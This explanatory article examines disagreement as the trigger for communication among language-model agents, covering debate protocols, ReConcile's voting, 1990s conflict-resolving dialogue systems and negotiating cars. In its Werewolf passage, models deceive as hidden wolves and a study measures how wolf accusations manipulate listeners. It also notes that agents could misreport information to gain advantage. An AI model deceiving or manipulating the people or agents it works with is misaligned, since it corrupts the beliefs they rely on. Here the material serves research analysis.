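# Disagreement as a trigger for communication between language-model agents

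## What it means for a disagreement to start a conversation between agents

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, with its own prompt, its own information and sometimes tools such as a code interpreter. Engineers often put several agents on one problem and let them send each other messages in ordinary language, so they must decide when the agents should talk. Messages use computation, and discussion can make a good answer worse as well as improve a bad one. Some systems therefore have agents talk only when they are in conflict, meaning that their answers, interests, evidence or plans are incompatible.

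The way to combine several agents that takes the least computation is a majority vote, in which each agent answers without communicating with the others and the most common answer becomes the group's answer. In multi-agent debate, the agents answer, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. One pass in which every agent reads the others' messages and replies is called a round. The agents reach a consensus when they all give the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

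*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave the procedure its standard form. In one of its examples, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent gets its algebra wrong, resorts to trial and error and answers 225. The second finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. Each then receives the other's solution and is asked to update its response. The first agent adopts the figure of 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds as 245 and answers 560. It reaches 595 only after another exchange. A change of answer during an exchange is called a flip, and this agent flipped twice, first from one wrong answer to another and then to the correct one.

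Three agents debating for two rounds solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. On grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0% and the vote 81.0%, with overlapping error margins. The debating agents also used more computation than the voting ones. Du and colleagues ran these tests on the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models.

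Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate. They count an exchange as a debate only if at least two agents discuss the same task and can make opposing arguments over multiple rounds, which rules out an agent criticising its own work. Of the 97 designs with a worked-out method for reaching a final answer, 46.4% counted votes after the debate and 20.6% required a consensus, usually with a cap on the number of rounds. Their taxonomy sorts debates by who takes part, how messages travel and how the group reaches its output, but it has no category for what starts a debate.

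### Schedules, triggers and stopping rules

The omission matters because designs that start and end quite differently are all called debate. Du and colleagues' agents talk on a schedule, with a fixed order and number of turns. If both agents had answered 595 from the start, they would still have received each other's solutions and the request to update, so disagreement gives them something to discuss but does not trigger the discussion.

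A trigger is a condition that makes agents start or continue an exchange when it holds. Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *From Soliloquy to Agora*, built a clean one into their system Agora-Opt. Two teams of agents, running on different models, each turn a planning problem stated in words into equations and code, run the code through a solver and obtain a number, for instance the lowest possible cost. Write v_A and v_B for the two numbers and ⊥ for a run that failed. A debate opens only if

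v_A = ⊥, or v_B = ⊥, or |v_A − v_B| > ε

where ε is a tolerance (0.05 in the experiments). No model has to judge whether the teams disagree, since a subtraction does the job. The condition is a little wider than disagreement, because it also holds when both teams fail and there are no two answers to compare. And it does not hold when both teams arrive at the same wrong cost. In other systems a separate component, a gate, decides for each question whether to open a debate.

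A stopping rule determines when a discussion ends. In ReConcile (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), for example, different models discuss a question until they agree or reach a round limit. A stopping rule resembles a trigger because both check whether the agents disagree. But if the agents agree from the outset, a trigger prevents any discussion, whereas a stopping rule that first applies after a round of discussion still lets them talk. Agora-Opt uses the same condition to start a debate and to end it. It rechecks the condition after every round and ends the debate once the numbers match. If they still differ after three rounds, it ends the debate anyway and keeps the solution that changed least between the last two rounds.

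Wang and Yang (2026), in *MediHive*, combined all of these in a system for medical questions. Each agent counts the group's first answers, and a debate opens if no answer reaches a threshold, such as 80% support. The debate runs for a fixed number of cycles (two in their example), regardless of what the agents write in the first. Afterwards the agents revise their answers over further rounds until they converge or reach a limit. Agents that agreed from the start skip the debate but still go through the revision rounds, so they communicate even when there is no conflict, and a conflict only changes the kind of conversation they have.

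How often disagreement starts a conversation depends heavily on the threshold the designer sets. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a study of panels of model judges, only 25% of candidates received a unanimous verdict before debate. A rule requiring debate unless everyone agreed would have opened one on the other 75%, though only 16% were close enough for replacing one vote to matter. The study also gives a reason to be wary of ending a debate once the judges agree. A single round removed much of the disagreement, but most of the convergence came from judges reconsidering and seeing the others' verdicts, and their arguments added little.

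### The survey's claim, and the games it uses as a contrast

In *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) survey agent systems by who talks to whom, when, about what and why. In a passage on competitive settings, they write that negotiation and reconciliation frameworks "treat conflict detection itself as the trigger for communication". By their account, hidden-role games reward deception, while these frameworks encourage agents to speak once a disagreement or inconsistency has come to light. This shifts the purpose of communication from belief manipulation toward conflict resolution. In belief manipulation, a speaker chooses what to say for its effect on what others believe, true or not. In conflict resolution, agents communicate to end a difference in a way that the evidence, or all parties' interests, support.

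Chen and colleagues cite two works for this claim: LLM-Deliberation (Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), a set of negotiation games among six parties with clashing interests, and ReConcile. The pairing is odd, because the negotiating parties have different goals, while the models in ReConcile are all trying to find the right answer. Chen and colleagues list ReConcile under competitive settings in the passage on conflict detection, then under cooperative settings on the next page, among systems in which the need to reduce uncertainty determines when agents communicate. Later they group it with systems that rely on structured turn-taking, which is closer to a schedule than to a trigger. The passage containing the claim doesn't describe how either system detects conflict, so the claim needs to be checked against each system.

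Werewolf is a party game in which a few players are secretly wolves. At night the wolves pick a victim, and by day everyone still alive talks in public and votes to eliminate a suspect. Playing a wolf well involves lying. Avalon, which *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (2023) uses to test reasoning under deception, is a board game with secret good and evil sides taken from Arthurian legend. *Game Arena* (2026), a set of competitive tests for language models, includes an eight-player Werewolf partly because models have to spot manipulation in one role and produce it in another. The rules usually fix when players may speak. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) instead has agents bid for the next turn, so choosing when to speak is part of the strategy too.

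In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how accusations change a listener's beliefs. They collected 1,224 messages from 200 games between models, in which one player suspected or accused another. They then put 40 configurations of open-weight models in the role of a surviving villager and asked how each message moved their beliefs, on a scale from −3 (toward villager) to +3 (toward wolf). A direct accusation moved belief about the target by an average of 0.98 when it came from a villager and 0.74 when it came from a wolf. When the listener already trusted the accuser, it made almost no difference whether the accuser was a villager or a wolf (0.94 and 0.96, counting milder suspicions as well). Models with at least 30 billion parameters resisted wolves they already distrusted, with an average shift of −0.12. Among the models tested, a wolf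 gains by accusing an innocent player, and gains most from listeners who trust it. The study included no closed frontier models, so the strongest current models may be harder to fool.

An accusation in Werewolf is a conflict between two players with incompatible views about who is a wolf, and the accused has good reason to reply. Disagreement therefore prompts plenty of talk in these games. They differ from other settings because some players benefit when others believe something false, and using disagreement to trigger communication doesn't change those payoffs.

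*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares two protocols that start from the same kind of disagreement, only one of which is an attempt to resolve it. In both, two model consultants begin with different answers. Under the debate protocol, each must defend its first answer and may not switch, so the exchange always runs to the turn limit and ends in disagreement. Under the collaborative protocol, both consultants are tasked with finding the correct answer. At each turn after the first, a consultant identifies a crux, a narrow point on which the dispute depends, revises the probability it assigns to each answer, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. Detecting a disagreement can determine when agents talk, but whether they then try to resolve it depends on their goals and on whether the rules let them change their answers.

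### Four kinds of conflict

What counts as settling a conflict depends on what the agents disagree about. In the treasure chest example, they had a conflict of answers, because they gave two different totals for the same question. Software can detect this conflict by comparing outputs, and at most one of the totals can be right.

Conflicts of interest hardly need detecting. *Tasks for agent-based negotiation teams* (2016), a review of older software agents, gives the example of electronic commerce, where buyers want low prices and sellers want high profits, so the conflict comes with the roles. No price is factually correct, and a good outcome is a deal that both sides prefer to no deal. In such a market, a rule that starts a conversation "when a conflict is found" would start one every time, so it would be hard to distinguish from a rule that starts conversations on a schedule.

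A conflict of evidence occurs when agents disagree because their sources do. Suppose one agent has read that a company opened in 1998 and another has read that it opened in 2001. Both may report their documents accurately and reason correctly, so more reasoning will not help. They have to find out which document is more reliable, or whether the two describe different companies with the same name. Sometimes they should report that the sources differ.

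Two plans conflict when carrying out one interferes with the other. According to the 2016 review, some systems in air traffic management draw an imaginary cylinder around each aircraft and report a conflict when two cylinders overlap. Other systems check for incompatible goals, or for an action in one agent's plan that threatens an action in another's. Plans can conflict even when neither contains a mistake, and changing one of them before anyone acts is enough to resolve the conflict.

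The same review cites a complaint that most AI researchers had studied how to reach agreement and very few had studied how to detect conflict. The taxonomy of Motger and colleagues has detailed categories for reaching agreement but none for starting a debate, which suggests that the imbalance has lasted.

### Counting repairs and breaks

For conflicts over answers, where someone knows the correct solution, there is a simple way to judge whether an exchange was worth having. Take the questions on which the trigger fired and compare the final answers with what a majority vote would have given. Then

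net gain = wrong answers repaired − right answers broken

Changes from one wrong answer to another count for nothing.

In an invented example, several agents answer 100 questions and disagree on 30, which starts a conversation on each of those 30. Before the agents talk, the majority vote is right on 14 of them and wrong on 16. Talking corrects 6 of the wrong answers and makes 2 of the right ones wrong, for a net gain of 4. The agents agree on the other 70 questions and so never discuss them, although 8 of those unanimous answers are wrong.

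| Invented example | Questions | Right by majority vote | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers differ, agents talk | 30 | 14 | 18 |
| Answers agree, no exchange | 70 | 62 | 62 |
| All questions | 100 | 76 | 80 |

This design can get at most 92 of the 100 questions right, because the agents never discuss the 8 on which they agree on a wrong answer. Any of those 8 that a discussion would have corrected is a missed conflict. Scheduling a discussion of all 100 questions could correct some of the 8, but it could also change some of the 62 unanimous right answers to wrong ones. If the extra discussions corrected 3 of the 8, they could spoil at most 3 of the 62, or about 5%, without doing net harm. In the invented example, discussion spoiled 2 of 14 right answers, or 14%. The comparison is rough, since unanimous answers are presumably harder to change than contested ones, but it shows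 why a designer might accept some missed conflicts.

The same sum can be written as a rate. If an exchange changes F answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and a share p of those changes are repairs, the net gain is F(2p − 1), which is positive only when p is above one half. In the example, p is 6 out of 8. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* cites a real case in which p was below one half. Other researchers had a language model read the full log of each debate and let it overrule the panel's majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, for a net loss of 1.37 percentage points. Reversals became safe only when the researchers gave the decision to a component trained to be conservative.

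## Dialogue systems of the 1990s that negotiated over conflicting beliefs

Programs started conversations over detected conflicts long before language models existed. Chu-Carroll and Carberry's 1994 paper *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues* described a prototype that advises university students on their courses. The student has a goal, such as a master's degree in computer science, and will carry out the plan, while the program has more information about courses and degree rules. When something the student proposes conflicts with the program's beliefs, the program opens a side discussion and returns to the main conversation once the two agree.

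In a Propose-Evaluate-Modify cycle, everything a speaker says counts as a proposal to add something to a shared plan. The listener evaluates the proposal against its own beliefs and either accepts it into the plan or proposes a modification. The first speaker evaluates the modification and may propose a change to it, so cycles can be nested.

A question can also imply a proposal. In one example, a student says she wants to satisfy her seminar requirement and asks who is teaching AI. The program infers that she means to take AI as her seminar. AI is not listed as a seminar course in its records, so it replies that taking AI won't satisfy the requirement and explains why. It doesn't name the teacher, because that information wouldn't help her meet the requirement.

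The program checks whether each step of a proposal contributes to the step above it, whether the student is able to take it, and whether a substantially better option exists. The last check broadens what counts as a conflict, since a valid proposal can still prompt an objection. Suppose a student who needs a theory course asks about CS621. The program scores the possible courses by multiplying the strength of each of the student's preferences by how well the course matches it, then adding up the products. CS601 gets 43 points out of 48 and CS621 gets 29, mostly because CS621 meets at 8 a.m. and this student has a very strong preference for later classes. The program therefore recommends CS601.

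### Disagreement as a condition the program can test

The follow-up paper, Chu-Carroll and Carberry, in *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation* (1995), turned from proposed actions to proposed beliefs. For a disputed item x, the rule that starts a correction applies when

believes(program, x is not acceptable) and believes(student, x is acceptable)

The program may not change x, and so the plan, until the student also believes that x is not acceptable. It therefore talks to the student to bring about that belief, which makes disagreement a trigger for communication in the strict sense.

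A belief here is a database entry with a strength. In the 1995 paper, that strength is warranted, strong or weak, depending on factors such as how expert the source is and how firmly the speaker stated the claim. When a student makes a claim and gives a reason, the program stores them as a small tree with the claim at the root and the reason below it. It also stores the link between them, the assumption that the reason supports the claim, which it can accept or reject separately.

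Evaluation starts from the bottom of the tree, since whether a reason holds up may decide whether the claim does. For each item the program collects its own evidence for and against, adds whatever it has accepted from the student, and compares the two sides. A piece of evidence is only as strong as its weaker part:

strength of evidence = min(strength of the reason, strength of the link)

Only the verdict on the root belief can start a negotiation. If the student and the program agree that Dr. Smith is not teaching AI but have different explanations, the program does not negotiate over the difference, because the explanation has no bearing on which courses the student should take. This shortens the dialogue but leaves false beliefs uncorrected, and one of them may matter later, for example when the student looks for a thesis supervisor. Agora-Opt has the same trade-off, since it ignores how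 the two teams arrived at their numbers.

### Dr. Smith's sabbatical

The 1995 paper follows one dispute from start to finish. The program says it thinks Dr. Smith is teaching AI next semester. The student replies that Dr. Smith isn't, and that he is going on sabbatical next year.

The program first evaluates the student's claim that Dr. Smith will be on sabbatical next year. It has two pieces of evidence against this claim. The first is that he has postponed his sabbatical until 1997. Both this belief and its link to his not being on sabbatical next year are warranted, so the evidence is warranted. The second is that he will not be a visitor at IBM next year. The link from this to his not being on sabbatical is warranted, perhaps because he has said he would spend a sabbatical only at IBM, but the belief is only strong, so the evidence counts as strong. The program rejects the sabbatical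 claim. It accepts the student's link from being on sabbatical to not teaching AI, since professors on sabbatical do not teach. The root claim, that Dr. Smith is not teaching AI, now has no accepted reason behind it and conflicts with the program's earlier belief, so the program rejects it and the negotiation begins.

The program can now dispute both the claim and the reason. It looks for the belief whose removal will settle the main disagreement, and it considers the options in a fixed order. It first predicts whether refuting the student's reasons would be enough. If so, it picks the smallest sufficient set of them. If not, it considers attacking the claim directly, and then attacking both. Chu-Carroll and Carberry put the reasons first because the student has just raised them, and returning to an earlier topic would be less coherent. Here the program predicts that a student who stops believing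 in the sabbatical will also give up the claim, so it disputes the sabbatical.

The program then decides how much to say. Because the student spoke firmly, a denial without evidence probably won't be convincing. The program predicts that either piece of evidence would be enough, so it chooses between them by applying three preferences in order: the evidence it is most confident in, then evidence that is new to the listener, then the shortest argument. The first preference already selects the postponement. The program says that Dr. Smith is not going on sabbatical next year and that he has postponed it until 1997. It doesn't explain how the second fact supports the first, because it assumes an ordinary student can infer the connection.

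If the student accepts this, the program can correct the proposal, and the side discussion ends. If the student has a counterargument, the program evaluates it as a new proposal. If the program finds that none of its evidence is likely to change the student's mind, the procedure returns no belief to dispute. The 1995 paper leaves open whether this can happen between collaborators, since a collaborator should reject a proposal only on strong evidence.

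### When the program cannot tell whether it disagrees

Chu-Carroll and Carberry's *Generating Information-Sharing Subdialogues in Expert-User Consultation* (1995) added a third outcome to accepting or rejecting a claim, "unsure", for when the evidence on the two sides is too close to decide. The program evaluates the main claim twice, once as if all the doubtful reasons were true and once as if it had rejected them all. If it accepts the claim both times or rejects it both times, the doubtful reasons make no difference and it doesn't ask about them. Otherwise it shares or requests information before deciding.

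A later example shows why the two evaluations help. A student says that Dr. Lewis is not the professor of CS682 because he is going on sabbatical. The program has weak evidence for the sabbatical (he has been at the university for six years) and strong evidence against it (he doesn't have tenure). With the student's statement added, the evidence slightly favors the sabbatical, but not by enough for the program to accept it. If the sabbatical were certain, the program would accept the student's claim about CS682. Without the sabbatical as evidence, it would leave the claim unresolved, so the sabbatical is the belief to discuss.

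*Collaborative Response Generation in Planning Dialogues*, a 1998 journal article by Chu-Carroll and Carberry, reports how people respond to proposals they reject or doubt. Chu-Carroll examined 3,377 turns of conversation about transport planning, air travel and choosing a film. Speakers rejected a proposal 133 times, and in 128 of those cases they modified it instead of dropping it. In another 29 cases the listener was unsure. The most common response, in 15 of these cases, was to mention the evidence behind the doubt and let the other person address it. For example, when told that the film *Crimson Tide* sounded too violent, one speaker asked whether the other hadn't liked *Red October*. In seven cases the listener asked why.

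Of the 162 proposals that listeners did not simply accept, 18% led to an exchange before the listener had decided whether there was a conflict. A trigger for communication that requires two firm, incompatible positions would miss those exchanges.

The transcripts also support the nested cycles. In one, a speaker plans to load oranges into a tanker car, and the partner says they need a boxcar. The first speaker insists on the tanker and gives way only after the partner explains that tankers are for orange juice, which they have yet to make. Other researchers had studied conversations in a library and found no negotiation that went beyond the first conflict and its immediate resolution, so the need for nesting probably varies with the task.

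To test their program, CORE (for "conflict resolver"), Chu-Carroll and Carberry showed ten students of computer science or linguistics several stretches of dialogue, along with the information available to the program. For each stretch, the judges rated CORE's reply and four alternatives, produced by altering its strategies, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the three cases where CORE negotiated over a conflict, its replies averaged 3.0, 3.6 and 3.8, against 2.85, 2.95 and 2.65 for the alternatives. The replies that the judges preferred to CORE's nearly always attacked the same belief but gave a different amount of evidence, more in one case and less in others. The test was small and rather lenient, because the judges never had to argue with the program, and it didn't show whether CORE's arguments would have persuaded a student planning a real degree.

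### Resolving a conflict by changing someone's mind

CORE is hard to place in the survey's contrast between belief manipulation and conflict resolution because it resolves conflicts by changing what the student believes. It chooses arguments based on their predicted effect on the student and on preferences taken from research on persuasion.

A distinction from argumentation theory, the study of how people reason with each other in conversation, helps here. Walton and Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), sorted dialogues into six main types by the situation they start from, the goal of the dialogue as a whole and the aim of each participant. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, reproduce the scheme. Three of the types begin with a conflict:

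| Type of dialogue | Starting situation | Joint aim | Each party's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by talking | Persuade the other |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests, with a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the most for oneself |
| Eristic (quarrelling) | Antagonism | Reach a provisional accommodation | Hit the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers |

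The remaining types are inquiry, deliberation and information-seeking, which start from ignorance or from a need to act.

In a persuasion dialogue, the participants share the aim of resolving a disagreement, and each also aims to persuade the other. When two colleagues argue well, for example, each tries to change the other's mind, and both would say they are trying to settle the matter. A system can therefore adopt conflict resolution as its purpose while its agents still try to influence each other's beliefs. Those attempts stay honest because the joint aim takes priority. As Walton and Macagno describe the theory, the individual aims are subordinate to it.

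According to Chu-Carroll and Carberry, this subordination requires a collaborator to change its own beliefs when the other side has a convincing case, rather than insist on winning. It must also not deliberately present false information, mislead, or withhold information for strategic use later. Belief manipulation involves choosing words for their effect on the listener, with indifference to whether they are true. CORE also chooses its words for their effect, but it argues only from beliefs it holds itself, while a wolf in Werewolf can argue from claims it doesn't believe.

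Krabbe and van Laar (2007), in *About Old and New Dialectic*, point out that two parties can negotiate by offer and counteroffer alone, without giving reasons. Usually they do give reasons, to show that the other's offer is inadequate or that their own is realistic. These reasons are mainly meant to get the other party to act, by lowering a demand or accepting an offer, though Krabbe and van Laar see some implicit persuasion in them too. A deal can therefore end a conflict of interests without changing either party's beliefs about the facts.

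Real conversations also move from one type to another. Walton and Macagno give the example of a homeowner who wants foundations five feet deep and a builder who proposes two. The builder points out that he gave way on steel girders for the roof and says it is the owner's turn to concede. The owner asks instead what the government standards are and how deep the neighbouring foundations go. This turns the negotiation into a search for information, after which they can resume bargaining better informed. Other shifts do harm. In another example, a wife offers to cook if her husband does the dishes, and he asks why he should, as though she had made a claim that needed defending.

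By this classification, the "collaborative negotiation" over Dr. Smith is a persuasion dialogue within a deliberation about which courses to take. The parties disagree about a fact, so a compromise would make no sense.

### Cars that reveal more as the conflict persists

*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) describes self-driving cars whose exchanges can begin with a question of fact and end with a bargain. Car A is approaching an obstacle in its lane on a two-lane highway, and car B is coming up from behind in the left lane. A's radar indicates that B is fast, while its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, indicates that B is slow. A keeps the two readings separate and considers both speeds possible.

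Contradictory readings do not amount to a conflict. If A is happy to wait until B has passed, its plan works whether B is fast or slow, and the cars have nothing to discuss. A has a problem only when no single plan works in every world it considers possible, given what B may do. Damm and colleagues define this in terms of joint plans, each with a part for A and a part for B. Let Φ_A be the most valuable set of goals that A can secure in all its possible worlds with B's help. A believes that a conflict is possible if, for every joint plan (δ_A, δ′_B) that secures Φ_A,

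some possible world contains a joint plan (δ′_A, δ_B) that secures B's best goals Φ_B, but (δ_A, δ_B) does not achieve Φ_A and Φ_B together

In other words, A's plan depends on B doing δ′_B, and B may have good reason to do δ_B.

The cars then work through four stages, each requiring more cooperation and leaving them less privacy than the last. In the first, they share observations. Suppose A wants to pull out behind B if B is fast and in front of B if B is slow. B reports that it is fast, A trusts the report more than its own sensors, and the conflict disappears. But if B is far enough away that it might still brake, A needs to know more than B's current speed. In the second stage, the cars therefore share parts of their strategies, and B can say that it won't slow down. If B doesn't disclose this, A moves to the third stage, where it shares its goals and asks B to respect them. B may agree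 to adopt A's goal as its own.

If all this fails, the cars negotiate over which goals to give up. In the example, both want to avoid a collision and drive fast, but A also wants to change lanes immediately. B is already in the fast lane, so the best achievable combination keeps both cars safe, lets B drive fast and makes A wait. The choice depends on a function that assigns a value to every combination of goals. Damm and colleagues say this function will have to reflect ethics and law, among other things, so whoever writes it has to settle the hardest part of the negotiation.

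The stages come in this order because many apparent clashes result from missing information, and it would be wasteful to sacrifice a goal over a faulty lidar reading. After each stage that yields something new, A looks for a workable plan again and stops as soon as it finds one. But the early stages depend on honest reports, and a slow B that would rather have A wait behind it could gain by reporting that it is fast.

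### Beliefs that a program can look up

CORE and the cars store their beliefs in a list, separate from what they say, that other software can inspect. A language model with a prompt has no such list. A programmer can look up CORE's beliefs about Dr. Smith, along with their strength and the grounds for them, and trace its reply to those entries. In the car system, a solver (a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true) finds where two plans conflict and extracts the observations responsible, so the car can ask about those observations. A language model can state its beliefs and attach a confidence score to them, but this is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that the model's answer depended on it.

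People had to write those lists by hand. CORE's knowledge base contained 29 objects, 14 rules of evidence and 43 recipes for actions, 25 of which were not specific to university courses. Its input was a diagram of the student's intentions and beliefs, which a separate component was supposed to infer from the student's words, and its output was a logical form that still had to be translated into English. To show that the method worked for other subjects, Chu-Carroll and Carberry worked through a conversation in which a librarian doubts that Michelangelo was an architect. Their explanation requires the librarian to have a "very strong" belief that artists are not architects, and they supplied that belief themselves.

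The car system has similar limits. Damm and colleagues tested it on what they call a toy example, in which two cars hop from position to position. Their procedure is guaranteed to finish only under assumptions they call artificial, including that the scene stays still while the cars communicate. It does not handle deadlock, where each car waits for the other to reveal its strategy first. They leave time limits to future work.

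A language model can follow the exchange about Michelangelo without hand-written rules about architects. The need for such rules was the main reason CORE was confined to a small domain. But language models have no belief tables to compare, so designers have to base their triggers on what the agents output, such as a final answer, a stated confidence or the result of running code.

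## ReConcile: discussion among different models until they agree

ReConcile detects conflict by comparing the models' final answers. Chen, Saha and Bansal built it in 2023 for OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Most debate systems at the time ran several copies of one model. Copies share their training data and tend to make the same mistakes, so a mixed group should disagree more often and benefit more from disagreeing.

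### What the models exchange

Each model first answers the question alone, writing out its reasoning and giving a confidence score between 0 and 1. A program then compares the three answers. If they match, that becomes the final answer and the models never communicate. If they differ, all three models receive a discussion prompt.

The prompt groups the agents' responses by answer. On a yes-or-no question, it might list two agents that answered yes and one that answered no, each with its explanation and confidence score. It asks the model to review these solutions, give its own answer and reasoning, and state which points of view it agrees or disagrees with and why. Grouping keeps the prompt orderly, but it also shows each model which side has more supporters, which could sway the model regardless of the arguments.

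The prompt also contains what Chen and colleagues call convincing samples. To find them, they looked for questions that a model got wrong at first but right after reading a human-written explanation. For example, ChatGPT answered no when asked whether the tongue is part of a creature's head. After reading that the tongue is inside the mouth and the mouth is part of the head, it answered yes. This example goes into the prompts for Bard and Claude 2 to show them what kind of explanation changes ChatGPT's answer. Each model sees four such samples for each of the other two.

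All three models then answer again, with new explanations and confidence scores, and the program compares their answers. The discussion ends when the answers match or after three rounds.

### A stopping rule that also starts the discussion

The paper presents the comparison as a way to end a discussion. In the pseudocode, though, the check comes at the top of the loop. The program holds discussion round r only if

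r ≤ R, and the answers from round r − 1 are not all the same

where R is the maximum number of rounds and round 0 is the set of independent answers. For r = 1, the condition therefore applies to answers that the models gave before any contact, and the stopping rule doubles as a trigger. Chen and colleagues confirm this in their analysis, where they describe the questions that enter discussion as those without an initial consensus. The survey's description of conflict detection as the trigger is accurate for ReConcile.

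ReConcile tests for conflict by comparing only the models' answers. Three models that all answer yes are not in conflict, even if their reasons are incompatible or each has a confidence of only 0.4. *RECSIP* (2025), which describes another method for comparing the answers of several models, wrongly says that ReConcile's discussion ends when the confidence scores reach a threshold. Such a rule would keep three models with low confidence in discussion after they had agreed. ReConcile has no such threshold and uses confidence only in the discussion and the vote.

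The trigger also saves computation. When the models agree at once, a question takes three calls, one per model. Only 12% of questions in GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 9% in Date Understanding (questions about calendar dates) took nine calls. Chen and colleagues describe nine calls as the worst case and equate them with three discussion rounds. They seem to count the initial answers as a round, but their accuracy figures include a third round after the initial answers, which would take twelve calls.

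### A vote that can overrule the majority

After each round, the program computes a team answer by a weighted vote:

team answer = the answer a with the largest Σᵢ f(pᵢ) · 1[aᵢ = a]

Here aᵢ is model i's answer and pᵢ its stated confidence. The term 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 if model i chose answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum adds up the weights of everyone who chose a. The function f converts stated confidence into a weight:

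| Stated confidence p | Weight f(p) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| At least 0.9 but below 1.0 | 0.8 |
| At least 0.8 but below 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 but below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

ReConcile converts the models' stated confidence because language models tend to report high confidence in everything, which makes it hard to tell sure answers from doubtful ones. The conversion table spreads the high scores further apart.

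Suppose ChatGPT answers yes with a confidence of 0.75, Bard answers yes with 0.7, and Claude 2 answers no with 0.95. A majority vote gives yes, and so does a vote weighted by the raw scores, by 1.45 to 0.95. After conversion, each yes vote is worth 0.3 and the no vote is worth 0.8, so the team answers no by 0.8 to 0.6. Small differences in reported confidence can change the result. If Bard had written 0.8 instead of 0.7, its vote would have been worth 0.5 and the two sides would have tied.

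Chen and colleagues chose the weights by trying several sets on two of their benchmarks. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, the weighted vote scored 79.0% and a majority vote scored 77.1%. Taking the most confident model's answer scored 74.7%, so relying on stated confidence alone was less accurate than combining all three models' answers.

Confidence also matters before the vote, because the models read each other's scores. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) offers a simple mathematical model of this. Each agent keeps a running total for every possible answer, and after each round it adds the confidence of every agent it heard from to the total for that agent's answer:

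new total for answer k = old total for k + sum of the confidences of the agents that answered k

An agent's belief in an answer is that answer's total divided by the sum of all the totals. An agent with totals of 2 for yes and 1 for no has a belief of 67% in yes. If it then hears one agent say yes with a confidence of 0.3 and another say no with 0.9, the totals become 2.3 and 1.9, and its belief in yes drops to 55%. If each opinion had counted as 1, the belief would have dropped only to 60%. The larger drop is an improvement if confident agents are more often right. But an agent that always states 0.9 influences the others just as much when it is wrong.

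### What voting gives and what talking adds

The main experiments ran the same 100 questions from each benchmark at least three times. On StrategyQA, ReConcile scored 79.0%, against 71.3% for the best debate among copies of one model (three of Claude 2). The lead was larger on Date Understanding (86.7% against 75.3%) and small on GSM8K (85.3% against 83.0%). The lead also held on the full test sets of StrategyQA (78.4% against 71.4% for multi-agent debate) and Date Understanding (84.5% against 72.4%).

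The debate baseline was easy to beat, however. A single Claude 2 scored 73.7% on StrategyQA, more than three copies of it debating, and ChatGPT and Bard also did worse in debate with their own copies than alone. Asking ChatGPT each question nine times and taking its most common answer gave 74.7%. A better way to see what discussion contributed is to follow ReConcile's own accuracy from round to round:

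| StrategyQA, % correct | ChatGPT | Bard | Claude 2 | Team vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 (independent answers) | 71.0 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Round 1 | 71.3 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| Round 2 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| Round 3 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 78.7 |

Voting among three different models without discussion scored 0.6 points above the best of the three. Two rounds of discussion added another 4.7 points, and a third added nothing. Discussion therefore repaired about five more answers per hundred questions than it broke. Chen and colleagues do not report repairs and breaks separately, so the gain could come from five repairs and no breaks, or from fifteen repairs and ten breaks.

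Five questions in a hundred is also weak evidence. The spreads reported in the paper, mostly between 1 and 2 points, measure how much scores vary when the same questions are run again. They don't include the sampling error from drawing only 100 questions, which is a standard error of about 4 points for a score near 79%. Comparing rounds on the same questions removes some, but not all, of that uncertainty. The full-test-set results aren't broken down by round, so they support ReConcile's lead over debate but don't show how much of that lead came from discussion.

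The initial prompt already contains the convincing samples, so round 0 was not a pure test of voting either. ChatGPT scored 67.3% when it answered without examples and 71.0% in round 0. The difference is within the noise, but a gain is what one would expect if the samples served as ordinary worked examples as well as teaching the models to persuade each other.

Chen and colleagues report that the models agreed on every question by round 3, whereas in the debate baseline 13% of questions remained unsettled after round 4. This seems inconsistent with the accuracy figures. If all three models agreed on every question, each would have the team's score, yet in round 3 the models scored about 77% and the team 78.7%. The two results may come from different runs, or the models may have kept answering after they agreed. Either way, full consensus with a team score of 78.7% would mean that all three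 models agreed on a wrong answer for about 21% of questions. The weighted vote would also make no difference, since any voting rule picks a unanimous answer. Its advantage over a simple majority must therefore come from questions on which the models still disagreed, and its score of 79.0% matches the team's score in round 2.

### Different models as a source of useful disagreement

To see which parts of ReConcile mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time:

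| Version of ReConcile | StrategyQA, % correct |
|---|---|
| Complete | 79.0 |
| No confidence scores, simple majority vote | 77.7 |
| Answers listed without grouping | 76.7 |
| No convincing samples | 74.5 |
| Three copies of ChatGPT | 72.2 |

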